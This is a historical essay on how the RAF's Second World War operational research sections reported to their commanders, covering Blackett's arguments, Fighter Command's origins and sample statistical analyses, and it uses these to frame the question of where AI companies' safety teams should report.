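# Whom should the analysts report to? Wartime operational research sections and AI safety teams

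## What was an operational research section, and what does reporting to someone involve?

Operational research is the scientific study of actual operations to help the people who run them make better decisions. The Royal Air Force (RAF) built up the practice during the Second World War by placing groups of scientists, most of them civilians, at the headquarters of its fighting commands. Each group was called an operational research section. It answered for its work to the commander-in-chief, the officer in charge of the command, not to the ministry and laboratories that made the command's equipment.

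AI companies now face a similar choice. Their safety teams, which test models for dangerous behaviour or capabilities and advise on training and release, can report to the executive in charge of building and selling the products, to the chief executive, or to the board. In both settings, specialists examine their colleagues' work, and someone has to receive the bad news. The RAF kept its arrangement going for most of the war, in several commands at once. The Air Ministry's official history, *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), describes it in some detail. The history is based mainly on accounts of the individual sections that the ministry collected after the war, so it is better evidence of who answered to whom than of how much good the sections did.

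### The commands and the ministries behind them

The RAF divided its fighting strength at home among three commands. Fighter Command defended Britain against air attack. Coastal Command protected shipping and hunted German submarines (U-boats). Bomber Command attacked Germany and occupied Europe, mostly by night. Each command's headquarters oversaw groups, which oversaw stations and squadrons.

The commander-in-chief, formally the Air Officer Commanding-in-Chief, worked through an air staff, the headquarters officers who planned and directed operations. A Senior Air Staff Officer led them. Separate headquarters branches handled operations, intelligence, navigation, signals and other matters.

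The Air Ministry in London, the government department that ran the RAF, was above the commands. It also procured the aircraft until 17 May 1940, when the government created the Ministry of Aircraft Production (MAP) to take over that work. MAP's duties, as listed in the Science Museum Group's *Ministry of Aircraft Production, Technical Committee*, covered the supply, inspection and repair of aircraft and their armament. According to Air of Authority's *Air Ministry Civil and Support Departments*, MAP took over the role and staff of the Air Ministry department for development and production. From then on, the people who developed RAF equipment worked for a different minister from the officers who flew with it.

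Technical establishments, which were government laboratories, designed, developed and tested equipment. The most important one for this report is the Telecommunications Research Establishment (TRE), which developed radar, the detection of aircraft and ships by radio echoes. It began in 1936 as Bawdsey Research Station, on the east coast. By the end of 1940 it had been renamed TRE and belonged to the Ministry of Aircraft Production (MAP).

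### Studying operations and designing equipment

The phrase "operational research" first meant research on fitting the new radar technology into RAF tactics, according to *The Origins of OR* from INFORMS, the American professional society for the field. By 1941 the phrase also covered help with tactics and planning where technology played no critical part.

Robert Watson-Watt, the first superintendent at Bawdsey, later wrote down criteria for operational research, which the Air Ministry quotes. The investigator uses scientific method to study actual operations, "current, recent or impending", at the request of the people responsible for them. The purpose is to make similar operations more effective and more economical in future. The definition therefore requires a customer. A laboratory scientist who studies an air raid to build a better radar set is not doing operational research, however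 careful his work.

The Air Ministry's historians apply this distinction quite strictly. In the autumn of 1940 TRE lent one of its officers, J. C. Kendrew, to Coastal Command, where he studied how a new airborne radar worked in service, taught squadrons about it and kept the command in touch with the laboratory. The historians do not call this work operational research in the proper sense. Watson-Watt's criteria are too narrow on one point, though, because a section could also study a subject that nobody had asked about.

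Gee, a radio aid that let a bomber's navigator fix his position from the timing of pulses sent by ground stations, is an example of the division of labour. TRE was responsible for developing such devices, while Bomber Command's section studied how much difference this one made over Germany. The section had already analysed navigators' logs from 178 sorties in 1941 and found that on 61 per cent of them the navigator never got a fix. After Gee came into use in March 1942, the section compared the first five months with the seven months before, using photographs taken at the moment of bombing to estimate the share of aircraft sent out that attacked the target area. The share rose from 33 to 44 per cent for German coastal towns and from 23 to 29 per cent for inland targets outside the Ruhr.

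Most of those targets lay beyond Gee's range, so it helped crews on the way but not in finding the target itself. The Air Ministry takes the modest gain as a sign that crews still needed help with finding the target. A before-and-after comparison can't show that Gee caused the whole rise, because the command was also trying in those months to concentrate its bombers over the target. Still, the example is typical of the method. INFORMS notes that much of the wartime work was collecting data and doing basic statistics, and that the heavier mathematics mostly came after the war.

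In 1945 the Air Ministry and MAP agreed on terms for the distinction. The Air Ministry's scientific adviser would advise on the "user" aspects of equipment, and MAP's would advise on the "producer" aspects, meaning research, development and production. Operational research belonged to the user side, but the separation was never strict. While a navigational aid was still in development, its designers normally consulted Bomber Command's section on matters such as how the aid should present information to the crew.

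### Founding dates and size

The first group started work in September 1939 at Fighter Command's headquarters at Stanmore, near London, under Harold Larnder, an engineer from Bawdsey. It took the name Operational Research Section in about June 1941. The same month, Coastal Command set up its own section under the physicist Patrick Blackett, who had joined in March as personal adviser to its commander-in-chief. Bomber Command set up a section on 18 September 1941 under B. G. Dickins, who came from MAP's directorate of scientific research. That autumn, Blackett's *Scientists at the Operational Level* (1941) made the case for placing scientists in commands. Overseas sections followed from 1942.

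The sections were small. According to the Air Ministry, 200 scientific officers were doing operational research across all home and overseas commands at the end of March 1945. Fighter Command's section, the largest at home, had 63 in 1943. Bomber Command's had 48 by 1944, with 34 assistants. Coastal Command's never had more than about 25 members, though six of them were or later became Fellows of the Royal Society.

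The analysts were not all eminent, and not all of them were physicists. The early staff at Fighter Command included a biologist, several botanists, graduates in English and geography, an insurance executive, and a mineralogist who became an expert on aligning aircraft guns. When some of the first members left to run new sections elsewhere, schoolmasters with degrees in physics or mathematics replaced them.

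### The parts of a reporting line

"Reporting to the commander-in-chief" can cover several relationships: who recruits and pays the section's staff, who sets their problems, who receives their findings, who decides who else may see them, and who judges the quality of the work. In a small firm one person may do all of this, but in the RAF these roles were split between more than one person.

MAP handled recruitment, and the sections drew their scientists exclusively from that ministry. Its Director of Scientific Research pointed this out when he claimed control of the Air Ministry's scientists as well, and R. S. Capon, a deputy director there, did valuable work in finding scientists for the sections. Administrative control is power over recruitment, pay, grading and posting, and it can be held by someone far removed from the person who directs the work. In an early example, the Stanmore group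 worked inside Fighter Command's headquarters while its parent laboratory, Bawdsey, continued to administer it. But the head of each section was directly responsible to his commander-in-chief for the section's work.

Larnder wrote the clearest account of the other parts. By June 1943 he was running Coastal Command's section, and he drew up rules for its reports, which the Air Ministry reprints. He wrote that the scope of a section's activities was "primarily a matter for the decision of Commanders-in-Chief", though a section could add subjects it thought it ought to report on. In practice the greater threat to a section's programme was routine work. Headquarters staffs tended to treat a section as a statistical office. At Fighter Command there was so much of this work that the section's staff grew, its scientific quality fell, and the section lost some of its character as a research group.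 Coastal Command gave the routine statistics to a separate small section, and Bomber Command gave them to a subsection with punched-card machines.

The section often gave its findings to the command in a note, a minute on a file or a conversation rather than a formal report. When it did write a report, Larnder wanted the draft sent to senior readers with comments from the branches concerned attached, so that they could study the criticism and the reply together. The section could use forceful wording inside the command. Larnder compared it to a court jester, who may say things that would give offence coming from anyone else, and he told his staff to use this privilege occasionally and never abuse it.

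To circulate a report, inside the command or beyond it, the section first had to agree the wording and a covering letter with the branch most concerned, and then get approval from the commander-in-chief or, in his absence, the Senior Air Staff Officer. The Air Ministry's Operational Research Centre passed reports between commands, but it had no authority over the sections and held back anything a commander wanted withheld.

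Larnder gave the example of an investigation that finds the best way to use a piece of equipment, and also finds that the command has consistently used it poorly. He thought the section should tell other commands about the best method, but rewrite the report so that they could not work out that the equipment had been used poorly. He saw no good in advertising the command's failings to people who could do nothing about them. The rule is reasonable as long as the commander acts on unwelcome findings about his own command. If he does not, the section has no approved way of telling anyone else.

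The command also judged the work. By Larnder's standard, if the air staff would not back a report's findings in its covering letter, the section "must reckon it has failed in serving its Command". A correct report that persuades nobody is therefore a failure. This standard keeps scientists from writing for each other, but it also gives them a reason to stay close to what their readers will accept. The first section had some protection from that pressure because its core consisted of permanent civil servants, whose livelihoods presumably did not depend on one commander's opinion.

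### The head of a section

In the home commands, the head of a section normally held the civil service grade of Principal Scientific Officer, which ranked with a wing commander. This made him junior to the heads of the air staff branches, whose methods he might have to criticise. Most of the scientists thought they should rank equally with their counterparts. The heads rose a grade only in the last stage of the war, with the honorary rank of group captain.

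The RAF offset the low grade in two ways. The head also held the title of Scientific Adviser to the Air Officer Commanding-in-Chief, and he could take a finding directly to the commander without the consent of anyone in between. At Bomber Command, Dickins could see the commander-in-chief at any time, although his section answered to the Senior Air Staff Officer and later, once the RAF had created the post, to the Deputy Commander-in-Chief. The section in South-east Asia was also part of the air staff and answered to its senior officer, an arrangement that the Air Ministry describes as common to the other theatres of war. Being "responsible to the commander-in-chief" therefore meant that the section worked for the commander and that its head could appeal to him when he met resistance lower down, but it did not always mean that the commander supervised the scientists from day to day.

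People disagreed about whether the scientists should have been civilians. The usual argument for civilian status was that it kept them impartial. The head of Fighter Command's section was unconvinced. He said that senior officers would generally listen to an expert who knew his job, and that taking the scientists into the Service would have settled problems over pay, allowances, transport and compensation for injury. Overseas, the scientists wore uniform and held honorary commissions, partly to make it easier to move around the battle area and partly in case the enemy captured them. The head of the Mediterranean section disliked even this, because he thought uniform gave none of the protection people expected and made it harder to talk to other ranks as equals.

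The scientists, whether or not they wore uniform, advised the staff officers, who made the decisions. Direct access let the head of a section make his case, but he could not stop an operation or insist on a change of tactics. Relations between scientists and staff depended largely on the commander-in-chief's own attitude to operational research, which the head's grade, title and direct access could do little to change.

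## Why did Blackett want the analysts on the commander's staff?

On 16 September 1941 Patrick Blackett, then at Coastal Command, explained the purpose of an operational research section to senior staff at the Admiralty, the department that ran the Royal Navy. He turned the talk into a note of a few pages, "Scientists at the Operational Level". The note helped him become the Admiralty's chief adviser on operational research. Miser (1980), in *Operations Research and Systems Analysis*, credits it with considerable influence on both sides of the Atlantic. Story (1968), in *A Short History of Operations Research in the United States Navy*, traces the US Navy's main wartime research group to it.

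Blackett wrote in his note that a section "should be an integral part of a Command" and should work closely with the command's departments. In the RAF, sections were also formally accountable to the commander-in-chief.

Most of Blackett's reasons are for putting scientists inside the headquarters, and fewer bear on who should be in charge of them. The two are separate, because a laboratory can station one of its own employees in a headquarters, and a commander can direct a team that works miles away.

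### The records were in the operations room

Blackett started with where the analysts' data was kept. An operations room, from which a headquarters directed its aircraft, held the signals, charts of aircraft tracks, combat reports and weather information. Secrecy generally kept these records from the technical establishments, so anyone who wanted to analyse them scientifically had to work in or near an operations room.

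Blackett described a typical piece of work in which the section takes the records of an operation, such as six months of air attacks on U-boats, and works out as numerically as possible what it achieved. The section then tries to explain the results from the other facts of the operation and the known performance of the weapons. Finally, it considers whether different tactics would do better. He thought that even collecting the data was enormously important, because operational staffs quite often did not know what their forces were achieving.

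The United States Navy had met the same difficulty in the First World War. In 1915 its civilian head, the Secretary of the Navy, set up a Naval Consulting Board of engineers and scientists under the inventor Thomas Edison. In the summer of 1917 Edison went to Washington to study submarine sinkings of Allied ships. According to Story, nobody had collected the figures, so Edison and his assistants had to compile them. For a later study of American coastal shipping, he got data from harbour masters and customs officials. Even the simplest tabulation showed that only 6 per cent of the merchant ships lost had gone down at night, and that captains were still following the coastal routes they had used before the war.

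This is a good argument for giving analysts access to the records, but it leaves open who should employ or direct them. The armed services set the secrecy rules themselves, so the RAF could have cleared a few laboratory scientists to work in its operations rooms while they still reported to the laboratory. Blackett also wanted the work done at commands, groups, stations or squadrons, as circumstances required, rather than in one building.

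### Officers who could do the work had other jobs

Blackett also explained why the commands could not leave the analysis to their own specialist officers. Many operational problems depend on probability and the theory of errors, in which most officers, unlike scientists, had no training. The most able officers might have learned these subjects, but they were necessarily in important executive posts and had no time for detailed analysis.

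Story reports that between the wars the US Navy relied on a few scientifically talented officers to do its analysis. They had no outside help, so their own abilities and backgrounds limited the work. The navy also routinely moved officers from post to post, which kept interrupting it. A civilian scientist who stayed with one command would at least have avoided these interruptions.

Sir John Slessor, one of the senior air commanders who praised the sections after the war, largely agreed with Blackett. The Air Ministry quotes his view that a professional warrior with many other preoccupations could not be expected to match the scientist's habit of thinking objectively and analytically. Slessor also insisted that scientists could not replace the commander or the staff officer, whose job was to know how men react to fear, fatigue and discomfort.

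The shortage of suitable officers explains why the commands needed scientists. It doesn't explain why those scientists should report to the commander, because a physicist employed by a laboratory understands probability as well as one on a commander's staff.

### Two weapons and six successes

Blackett illustrated the need for scientific judgement with a problem. A Service technical department has calculated that weapon A is 50 per cent more efficient than weapon B, but over a given period of operations A has two successes and B has four. Does this prove that B is the better weapon?

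He did not work out an answer, but he named the tool for it, the Poisson distribution. This describes how widely counts of independent events scatter around their average. If a weapon averages *m* successes in a given period, the chance that it will have exactly *x* successes is

e^(−m) × m^x / x!

where e is about 2.718 and x! means x multiplied by every smaller whole number down to 1. When the average is low, the scatter is wide. A weapon that averages three successes will have one or none in about 20 per cent of periods and five or more in about 18 per cent, without any change in the weapon or the crews.

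To apply this to Blackett's problem, suppose that crews made equal numbers of attacks with each weapon. If the calculation is right, A should have 1.5 successes for every one of B's. Given that there were six successes altogether, each of them then has a probability of 1.5/2.5, or 0.6, of belonging to A. The question becomes one about six tosses of a weighted coin. The chance that A has two successes or fewer is

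0.4^6 + 6 × 0.6 × 0.4^5 + 15 × 0.6^2 × 0.4^4 ≈ 0.18.

The same method gives the chances for other assumptions about the weapons.

| If in truth... | Chance that A has two or fewer of the six | Chance that A has exactly two |
|---|---|---|
| A is 50 per cent better | 18% | 14% |
| The weapons are equal | 34% | 23% |
| B is 50 per cent better | 54% | 31% |

So the answer to Blackett's question is no. If the technical department is right, a result at least this bad for A will still turn up nearly one time in five. The result slightly favours B, since it is 2.25 times as likely if B is 50 per cent better than A as it is if A is 50 per cent better than B. An officer who thinks one of those two statements must be true, and who was 80 per cent confident in the calculation before seeing the record, should still be 64 per cent confident in it afterwards.

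This result depends heavily on the assumption that crews used A and B in equal numbers of attacks. If they had used B in twice as many attacks as A, the chance of two or fewer successes for A, correctly calculated, would rise to 49 per cent, and the record would not be surprising. The number of attacks with each weapon and the weather and light during them were available in the operations room, and a laboratory that knew only the score could not have judged what it meant.

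More data would help. With ten successes for A and twenty for B, the same proportions as before, the chance of A doing this badly would be about 0.3 per cent if the calculation were right and about 5 per cent if the weapons were equal. Large numbers of operations were more orderly than many of the scientists had expected. Miser quotes two American pioneers of the field, Philip Morse and George Kimball, who wrote in 1946 that large bodies of men and equipment behave "in an astonishingly regular manner". But in a war the command often has to choose before more data come in.

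Blackett concluded that problems like this require "the highest scientific judgement". The example also supports the view that the judge should have no stake in either weapon, though he did not go on to say so. The department that made the calculation can correctly say that six successes do not refute it, and the designers of B can correctly say that the only evidence from real operations favours B. Because the numbers do not settle the question, an analyst can reach the answer he would like without making any mistake in the arithmetic. An analyst whose promotion depended on the designers of A would therefore be badly placed to judge.

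The Air Ministry records some pressure of this kind. The sections tended to become a "sales agency" for devices from TRE, the radar laboratory, but they resisted this. They sometimes argued with TRE, and the equipment was usually better for it. This is consistent with the idea that it helped the sections to report to someone other than TRE, although nobody can say how the same scientists would have behaved on TRE's staff.

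Being independent of the designers does not make a scientist neutral. Air Vice-Marshal Donald Bennett complained that scientists tended to have preconceived ideas and then set out to prove them. A scientist can be as attached to his theory as an engineer is to his bomb, and changing whom he reports to will not remove that bias.

### Requirements for new equipment

Blackett's note describes asking for new devices and weapons as one of a command's most important duties. A request normally went from the command to a ministry department, and from there to a technical establishment. Blackett described the department as part filter, part specialist body and part post office. Of the people involved, only those at the command and its groups and stations knew what was really happening in operations.

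Blackett therefore thought that officers might request something that did not meet their real need or could not be built. To avoid both mistakes, officers and scientists had to consider the requirement together at the command before it went up the chain. The section could explain the facts of operations to the laboratories and the technical possibilities to the staff. Blackett wrote that the lack of such discussion had already wasted considerable war effort, but he gave no examples.

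The Air Ministry's history gives an example from Coastal Command's early days, when the command decided to go ahead with a 600-pound bomb as a substitute for the 250-pound depth charge at a meeting where the operational research section had no representative. The historians consider the decision almost certainly a mistake, because the depth charge remained the best weapon of its type throughout the war. They add that a 100-pound bomb would have been better if a substitute had been needed. The section was already at the headquarters, but it still needed an invitation to the meeting.

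Blackett wanted a section to be an additional link between the laboratories and the squadrons, staffed by people who understood both sides. He said it should not be the only channel through which a technical establishment learned about operations, and that direct contact between establishments and operational units was generally essential. The section could also act as a liaison during a new weapon's first months in service. Wartime weapons reached the squadrons relatively untested, so Blackett thought the command should treat those months as an extension of the trials.

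These liaison duties are a reason for the section to know the staff well and take part in their discussions. They are a weaker reason for it to report only to the commander, because a liaison officer needs the trust of both sides. A laboratory could reasonably suspect someone who answers only to the user of exaggerating the user's complaints.

### Acting on a finding

The work Blackett described ends with a possible change of tactics. He left largely unspoken the premise that only the command can order such a change. A laboratory can alter a bomb, but it cannot order crews to fly at a different height or search a different stretch of sea.

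Blackett also wanted the section and the controllers, the officers who directed aircraft from the ground, to arrange some operations to double as experiments that would settle a doubtful point. His example was the choice between patterns of anti-submarine sweep. Mathematics could partly compare the patterns, but a proper answer required tests in actual operations, perhaps over a long time. Such a test uses real crews and may send them out for a while on what turns out to be the worse pattern. A visiting scientist could suggest one, but would need the agreement of someone with authority over the aircraft.

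Edison's later work suggests what can happen when analysts have no link to that authority. Based on his figures, he proposed that merchant ships change their routes, cross the danger zone only at night, and spend the day anchored in protected harbours too shallow for a submerged submarine to approach. He used a pegged board to test routing methods, laying it over a chart of British waters divided into squares 40 miles across. One player tried to bring 30 ships into port while the other tried to intercept them with 13 submarines. With some methods, surprisingly few ships came within sight of a submarine. Edison also concluded that zigzagging was useless or harmful for convoys slower than 10 knots, because the longer voyage reduced how much cargo the ships could carry.

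Edison's board was attached to the Secretary of the Navy, not to the Chief of Naval Operations, who ran the fleet. Story found little evidence that anyone used the recommendations in the report on British and French ports. He thinks this was probably because a civilian board was advising a civilian, and that operational commanders might have used more of the results if the board had worked at their level.

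This is plausible, but the case is weaker than it looks. The ships were merchant vessels using British and French ports, so even the Chief of Naval Operations could not simply have ordered them to sail at night. The Navy Secretary's office probably forwarded the report to the Admiralty in London. A scientist on an American admiral's staff might well have been just as disappointed. Edison's experience is better evidence that findings need to reach someone who can act on them than that the American fleet's commander could have done so.

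### Sitting near the commander and answering to him

In 1943 the RAF briefly moved Fighter Command's operational research section from the headquarters at Stanmore to Garston, near Watford. According to the Air Ministry's history, this separated the section from the operations and intelligence branches, and its work soon fell below standard. As far as the history shows, the section still belonged to the same command, so distance alone seems to have harmed its work. This is only a rough comparison, because the historians don't explain how they judged the work, and the section was already suffering from too many statistical chores.

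The commander-in-chief of Bomber Command also wrote that attaching scientists for short periods could never be as satisfactory as having them "share the life of the Command". His remark is about how long the scientists stay and how well they know the work. A laboratory could meet both conditions by posting a scientist to the headquarters for two years.

The Americans took up Blackett's idea but organised it differently. The US Navy's anti-submarine group started in April 1942 at the request of the officer in charge of the Atlantic Fleet's anti-submarine unit, and later became part of the headquarters of the commander-in-chief of the whole fleet. The Operations Research Group's *ORG Summary Report* (1945) describes a plan of organisation that cut across command boundaries. The group worked for the Army Air Forces as well as the navy, and the Air Ministry judged that the airmen cooperated with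 it at least as well as the sailors did, although it was under the Navy Department. Analysts could evidently get cooperation from people who had no authority over them. But the group belonged to a very senior headquarters, so its experience does not show that it could have done as well under a laboratory.

Reporting to the commander helps when a finding is unwelcome to part of his staff or a proposal involves several branches. A section under the head of the navigation branch would find it awkward to report that navigation was the problem. The commander can hear the complaint, decide between branches, release aircraft for a trial and order a change of tactics. He also has less reason than a laboratory to defend a particular piece of equipment. These are good reasons for analysts to report to someone senior outside the organisation that made the equipment.

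Blackett returned to the question in 1950, when he named three things that had been new about the work: the level at which scientists did it, their comparative freedom to look for their own problems, and its closeness to executive action. Placing a section at a commander's headquarters provides the level and the closeness to action. Freedom to choose problems is harder to reconcile with reporting to the commander, because he can protect the scientists from everyone else's requests but can also tell them what to leave alone. Larnder's 1943 rules for reports left that power with the commanders.

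Deciding who should read the findings raises a similar difficulty. In 1941 Blackett wanted a section's periodic reports to circulate widely, down to the aircrews in the squadrons, unless secrecy prevented it. He expected this to improve the crews' grasp of tactics. Under Larnder's rules two years later, the commander's wishes could also limit who read a report.

The sections also lacked coordination because they answered to separate commanders, and according to the Air Ministry this was becoming noticeable by the middle of 1943. The historians say, for example, that more unified direction would have helped the sections' work on planned flying and planned maintenance, which were methods of getting more flying out of the available aircraft and men.

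Blackett hoped that scientists could encourage numerical thinking about operations and so help to avoid "running the war by gusts of emotion". Putting them on the commander's staff works best in cases like his two-weapon problem, where the commander wants the better weapon and doesn't mind which it is. If the figures instead compared the commander's own favoured tactics with an alternative, six successes would leave just as much room for judgement, but the analysts would be reporting to someone with a stake in the answer.

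## How did Fighter Command's section come to answer to its commander?

When Blackett wrote his note, Fighter Command already had a section that answered to its commander-in-chief. Nobody had planned this arrangement. The section began as a detachment from Bawdsey, the radar laboratory, and did some of its best-known work before the command had formal authority over it. According to INFORMS, the only published history of operational research at Fighter Command is the Air Ministry's, so there is little to check its praise against.

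### From Bawdsey to Stanmore

Wood writes in *The Battle Re-Thought* that people in the 1930s widely accepted that the bomber would always get through. From 1936 Fighter Command, under Air Chief Marshal Sir Hugh Dowding, had to build defences that could stop daylight raids or inflict losses too heavy for them to continue. Radar could warn of a raid, but the command still had to turn the warning into orders. Coastal radar stations sent their readings to a filter room, where filterers combined them into one track for each formation of aircraft. Tellers passed the tracks to operations rooms, where plotters displayed them and controllers directed the fighters.

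In August 1938 a team from Bawdsey under E. C. Williams studied this process during the annual air exercises, when five stations were working in south-east England. The stations measured distance to within a mile or two, but an error in direction could misplace an aircraft by 10 or 20 miles. Williams's team found that the best basic method was "range-cutting", which fixes an aircraft's position using only its distance from each of two stations.

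Suppose that two stations stand 30 miles apart on a straight coast, and that the first measures an aircraft at 50 miles and the second at 40. The aircraft's distance along the coast from the first station is

(50² − 40² + 30²) / (2 × 30) = 30 miles,

so it is directly opposite the second station, 40 miles out. If the first station's reading is a mile too long, the calculated position moves by less than two miles. The method runs into trouble when the sky is crowded. With five formations in view, the distances from two stations can cross at up to 25 points, of which only five are real, and the filterer needs the unreliable directions to help sort them out.

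The team also had to judge the radar operators' skill. Airmen who had operated the radar for two or three hours a day over six months turned out to be better at it than the scientists.

A. P. Rowe, who became Bawdsey's superintendent in 1938, sent a second group under G. A. Roberts to watch the controllers at work in the fighter groups' operations rooms. The RAF adopted most of their recommendations at once. Roberts started with communications equipment but moved on to what the Air Ministry calls "the wider field of the executive officer responsible for the control systems". So he was already thinking about the commander's problems while he worked for a laboratory.

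Williams's team moved to Fighter Command's headquarters at Stanmore for the summer exercises of 1939, when the RAF ran the filter room there in its first major test. The team was so useful that Dowding asked for a permanent section. His Senior Air Staff Officer, Keith Park, pressed Bawdsey to release Roberts's group as well. By the outbreak of war both groups were at Stanmore under Harold Larnder.

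Larnder's title was Liaison Officer to the Directorate of Communications Development, the Air Ministry branch that developed radio equipment and controlled Bawdsey. Bawdsey still administered his section, so on paper he represented the equipment developers at the headquarters. The air staff seem to have seen him that way too. The Senior Air Staff Officer sent him appreciative notes after successful interceptions, as if the section stood for the whole radar chain and the research behind it.

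### Sholto Douglas's condition

By the end of 1940 the section had passed to Robert Watson-Watt, who was now Scientific Adviser on Telecommunications at the Air Ministry, instead of following its laboratory into MAP. By then the section was also doing a lot of work on problems that concerned only Fighter Command, and the air staff had come to depend on it.

Air Marshal Sir Sholto Douglas, who succeeded Dowding in November 1940, insisted that the section answer to him for its work, though the Air Ministry kept nominal control. When the group became the Operational Research Section in 1941, Larnder also became Scientific Adviser to the commander-in-chief. Coastal and Bomber Commands followed this precedent when they set up their own sections that year.

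The timing fits the spread of operational research beyond radar. A telecommunications adviser in London was a natural chief for a radar group, but less so for people studying fighter tactics.

The new reporting line also prevented a conflict of interest that Douglas may not have foreseen. In 1942 Watson-Watt took an additional post at MAP, as Vice-Controller of Communications. If the section had still answered to him for its work, he would have overseen its assessments of equipment that his own ministry produced.

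### The reasons for civilians at a headquarters

Putting civilians in an operational headquarters was unusual, and the Air Ministry gives three reasons for it. First, radar was a new conception of warfare, and apart from two or three RAF officers, only the civilians at Bawdsey understood it. Second, scientists were better suited to analysing operations, if only because the RAF's technical officers cared more about the equipment than about the wider implications of using it. Third, the scientists could send information back to Bawdsey to help develop further radar devices.

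None of these is a reason for the section to answer to the commander. The need to inform Bawdsey is, if anything, a reason for keeping the section under the laboratory. The complaint about technical officers comes closest, because people who care mainly about equipment are more likely to ask whether a set works than whether the command is using it well. But that complaint could also apply to a laboratory's engineers, and most of the section's senior staff were engineers. Of the permanent civil servants at its core, only Williams had done academic research. Working every day with controllers and filterers probably changed what the staff paid attention to more than any difference in training did.

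The link with the laboratory was valuable in the first year because Larnder's criticism of existing equipment could reach people able to build something better. In August 1940, while the laboratory still administered his section, Larnder pointed out that the existing stations were poorly suited to guiding a fighter close to a bomber at night, and suggested that a modified version of one type could do it. TRE and the Royal Aircraft Establishment, another government laboratory, then devised equipment for the purpose. Six of the new stations were working by the end of the year.

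### The radar chain under mass raids

During the German mass raids in the late summer of 1940, so many aircraft appeared at once that the reporting system sometimes became saturated. The section was asked to find out why. To find the weakest links, its members tested how much information radar operators, tellers, plotters and others could handle. Meanwhile, observers on duty in the filter room kept records so that the section could compare the test results with what happened in practice.

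F. L. Sawyer, L. G. H. Huxley and Williams wrote the report, which described past and likely future air activity and set out the system's deficiencies. It recommended that filtering for most of the country no longer take place in a single room at Stanmore, and that stations have special methods for reporting heavy traffic. It also recommended giving each of the main long-range stations an "operations console", from which a specially trained officer could supervise the information going out.

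The console would give the supervisor a second copy of the operator's radar picture. A sheet of steadily moving paper beside it would record each aircraft's distance over time. The shape of the line would show whether the aircraft was heading straight for the station or crossing in front of it, and would help the supervisor tell two formations apart after their signals had merged. The report also recommended that designers pay more attention to operators' comfort, since industry already knew that small details affected how well people could concentrate.

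The RAF acted on many of these proposals. A first console was ready for trial later in 1940 at Dunkirk, a radar station in Kent. The section and No. 60 Group, the RAF formation that ran the stations, wrote instructions for each member of an operations room crew. The section also held conferences for users and designers, and arranged for plotters and radar operators to exchange jobs temporarily so that each understood the other's work.

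Moving filtering out to the groups was harder because it meant drawing boundaries between radar areas and rearranging telephone lines, even though half a dozen stations might see aircraft across a boundary. Separate filter rooms were starting up in the north of Scotland and the west of England before the report came out. The Air Ministry credits the section with persuading the command to divide the rest of the chain, from Aberdeen to the Isle of Wight, and says that the Stanmore room would otherwise have become congested. That may be right, but others might have reached the same conclusion as traffic grew.

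A better sign of the report's quality is how long people used it. The system for reading and passing on radar information changed little for some years after the war, and the report circulated in NATO countries as a guide to the standard a well-trained organisation should reach.

The section produced this frank list of deficiencies before it formally answered to the commander. But most of the recommendations were about supervision, training and the division of work between groups. The laboratory could accept them without admitting that its radar was bad, so they were not a hard test of the section's independence.

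### The loss calculations for Dowding

The section also helped Dowding in an argument about strategy before its reporting line changed. During the Battle of France, the War Cabinet pressed him to give up squadrons to reinforce the RAF there. According to HyperWar's *Norway to Dunkirk*, a chapter from an official history, the RAF had 57 fighter squadrons in spring 1940, but six were in France. That already left him with only 51 at home, when he needed at least 52.

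At Dowding's request, the section calculated how quickly the command would cease to be an effective fighting force if it kept losing aircraft at the French rate. The Air Ministry says that the mathematics was very simple and the figures for losses and replacements were crude. It does not give the figures, but a calculation of this kind needs little more than

days left = (aircraft now − minimum needed) / (daily losses − daily replacements).

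The National Archives' *Miracles and myths* reports that the RAF lost 106 fighters at the end of the campaign, during the nine days of the Dunkirk evacuation, and that Fighter Command then had 570 operational fighters. At that rate of about 12 a day, Fighter Command would have lost half of its fighters in about 24 days with no replacements, or in about seven weeks if the factories had replaced half the losses. Crude figures are good enough for this argument when losses far exceed replacements, but a small error in either can change the answer by months when the two are close.

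According to Dowding's despatch in The Gazette, the government's official journal, the Air Ministry's organisation staff had already estimated in 1939 that three months of fighting would reduce the fighter force to 26 squadrons. The section redid the calculation with losses from a real campaign, at the moment when Dowding needed it.

Nobody knows how much the calculation affected the decision. In the most dramatic account, Larnder drew graphs the night before a meeting in May 1940, and they helped Dowding win over Churchill. The Air Ministry says only that Dowding "presumably" used the calculations to support his own judgement. It places his request shortly before the final collapse of France, which came in June. In The Gazette, Dowding recalled asking to appear before the War Cabinet in the latter part of May. He also gave ministers an assessment on 3 June, so it is uncertain which discussion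 the figures were for.

By June the condition of the squadrons also mattered. Dowding warned on 3 June that he could not guarantee air superiority for more than 48 hours, a far shorter time than any simple count of aircraft would suggest. After Dunkirk he had only three day-fighter squadrons that had not fought over the Continent, and 12 were in the front line for the second time. The section's formula left out exhaustion and disorganisation, so it may have made his position look better than it was.

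According to Aviation Classics' *The letter that changed the course of history*, Churchill telegraphed from France for more squadrons despite the case for holding them back, then cancelled the order three days later. All but three of the Hurricane squadrons in France then came home. The German advance was reason enough to bring them back, regardless of Dowding's figures.

Historians also disagree about whether Britain was right to hold so much back. *The Royal Air Force in the Battle of France*, subtitled "A Failure to Commit", treats 10 to 15 May as a lost opportunity. The German plan depended on crossing the river Meuse by the end of 13 May, so aircraft sent early might have achieved more than the same aircraft sent later. The section's calculation could not settle the question, because it measured only how much sending more squadrons would weaken Britain's defences. The man responsible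 for defending Britain could reasonably ask about that. The War Cabinet also had to weigh what the squadrons might do for France, but the section had worked out only the side that supported its commander.

### After the change of line

By the time Douglas insisted on his condition, the section had already criticised the radar chain and given a commander figures to use against ministers. Early in 1940 it recommended that filterers should be officers, because the non-commissioned wireless operators who did the job lacked authority over the stations, and the command agreed. It also persuaded headquarters to allow each station an hour a day for maintenance, arguing that a planned gap in radar cover would prevent worse random failures.

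Dowding and Park had asked for the scientists, so the laboratory's formal control seems to have made little difference while everyone agreed on what the scientists should do. Douglas's rule settled who would decide if the laboratory and the command disagreed. It also gave the section a place at the headquarters that did not depend on the laboratory's willingness to lend its staff. The history mentions no dispute that tested the rule.

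A commander's support could speed up the section's work, as it did later in the war. In 1942 British fighters over northern France were at a disadvantage because German radar gave the enemy early warning. The section studied whether the filter room could help and found its information too slow and inaccurate. It proposed a radar station from which a controller could direct the fighters himself. In May Douglas ordered immediate improvements to aircraft reporting, and the equipment for an experimental station received the highest priority. The section found a site at Appledore in Kent and worked with TRE on the layout. The station was working by June and starting to control fighter sweeps by the end of the year.

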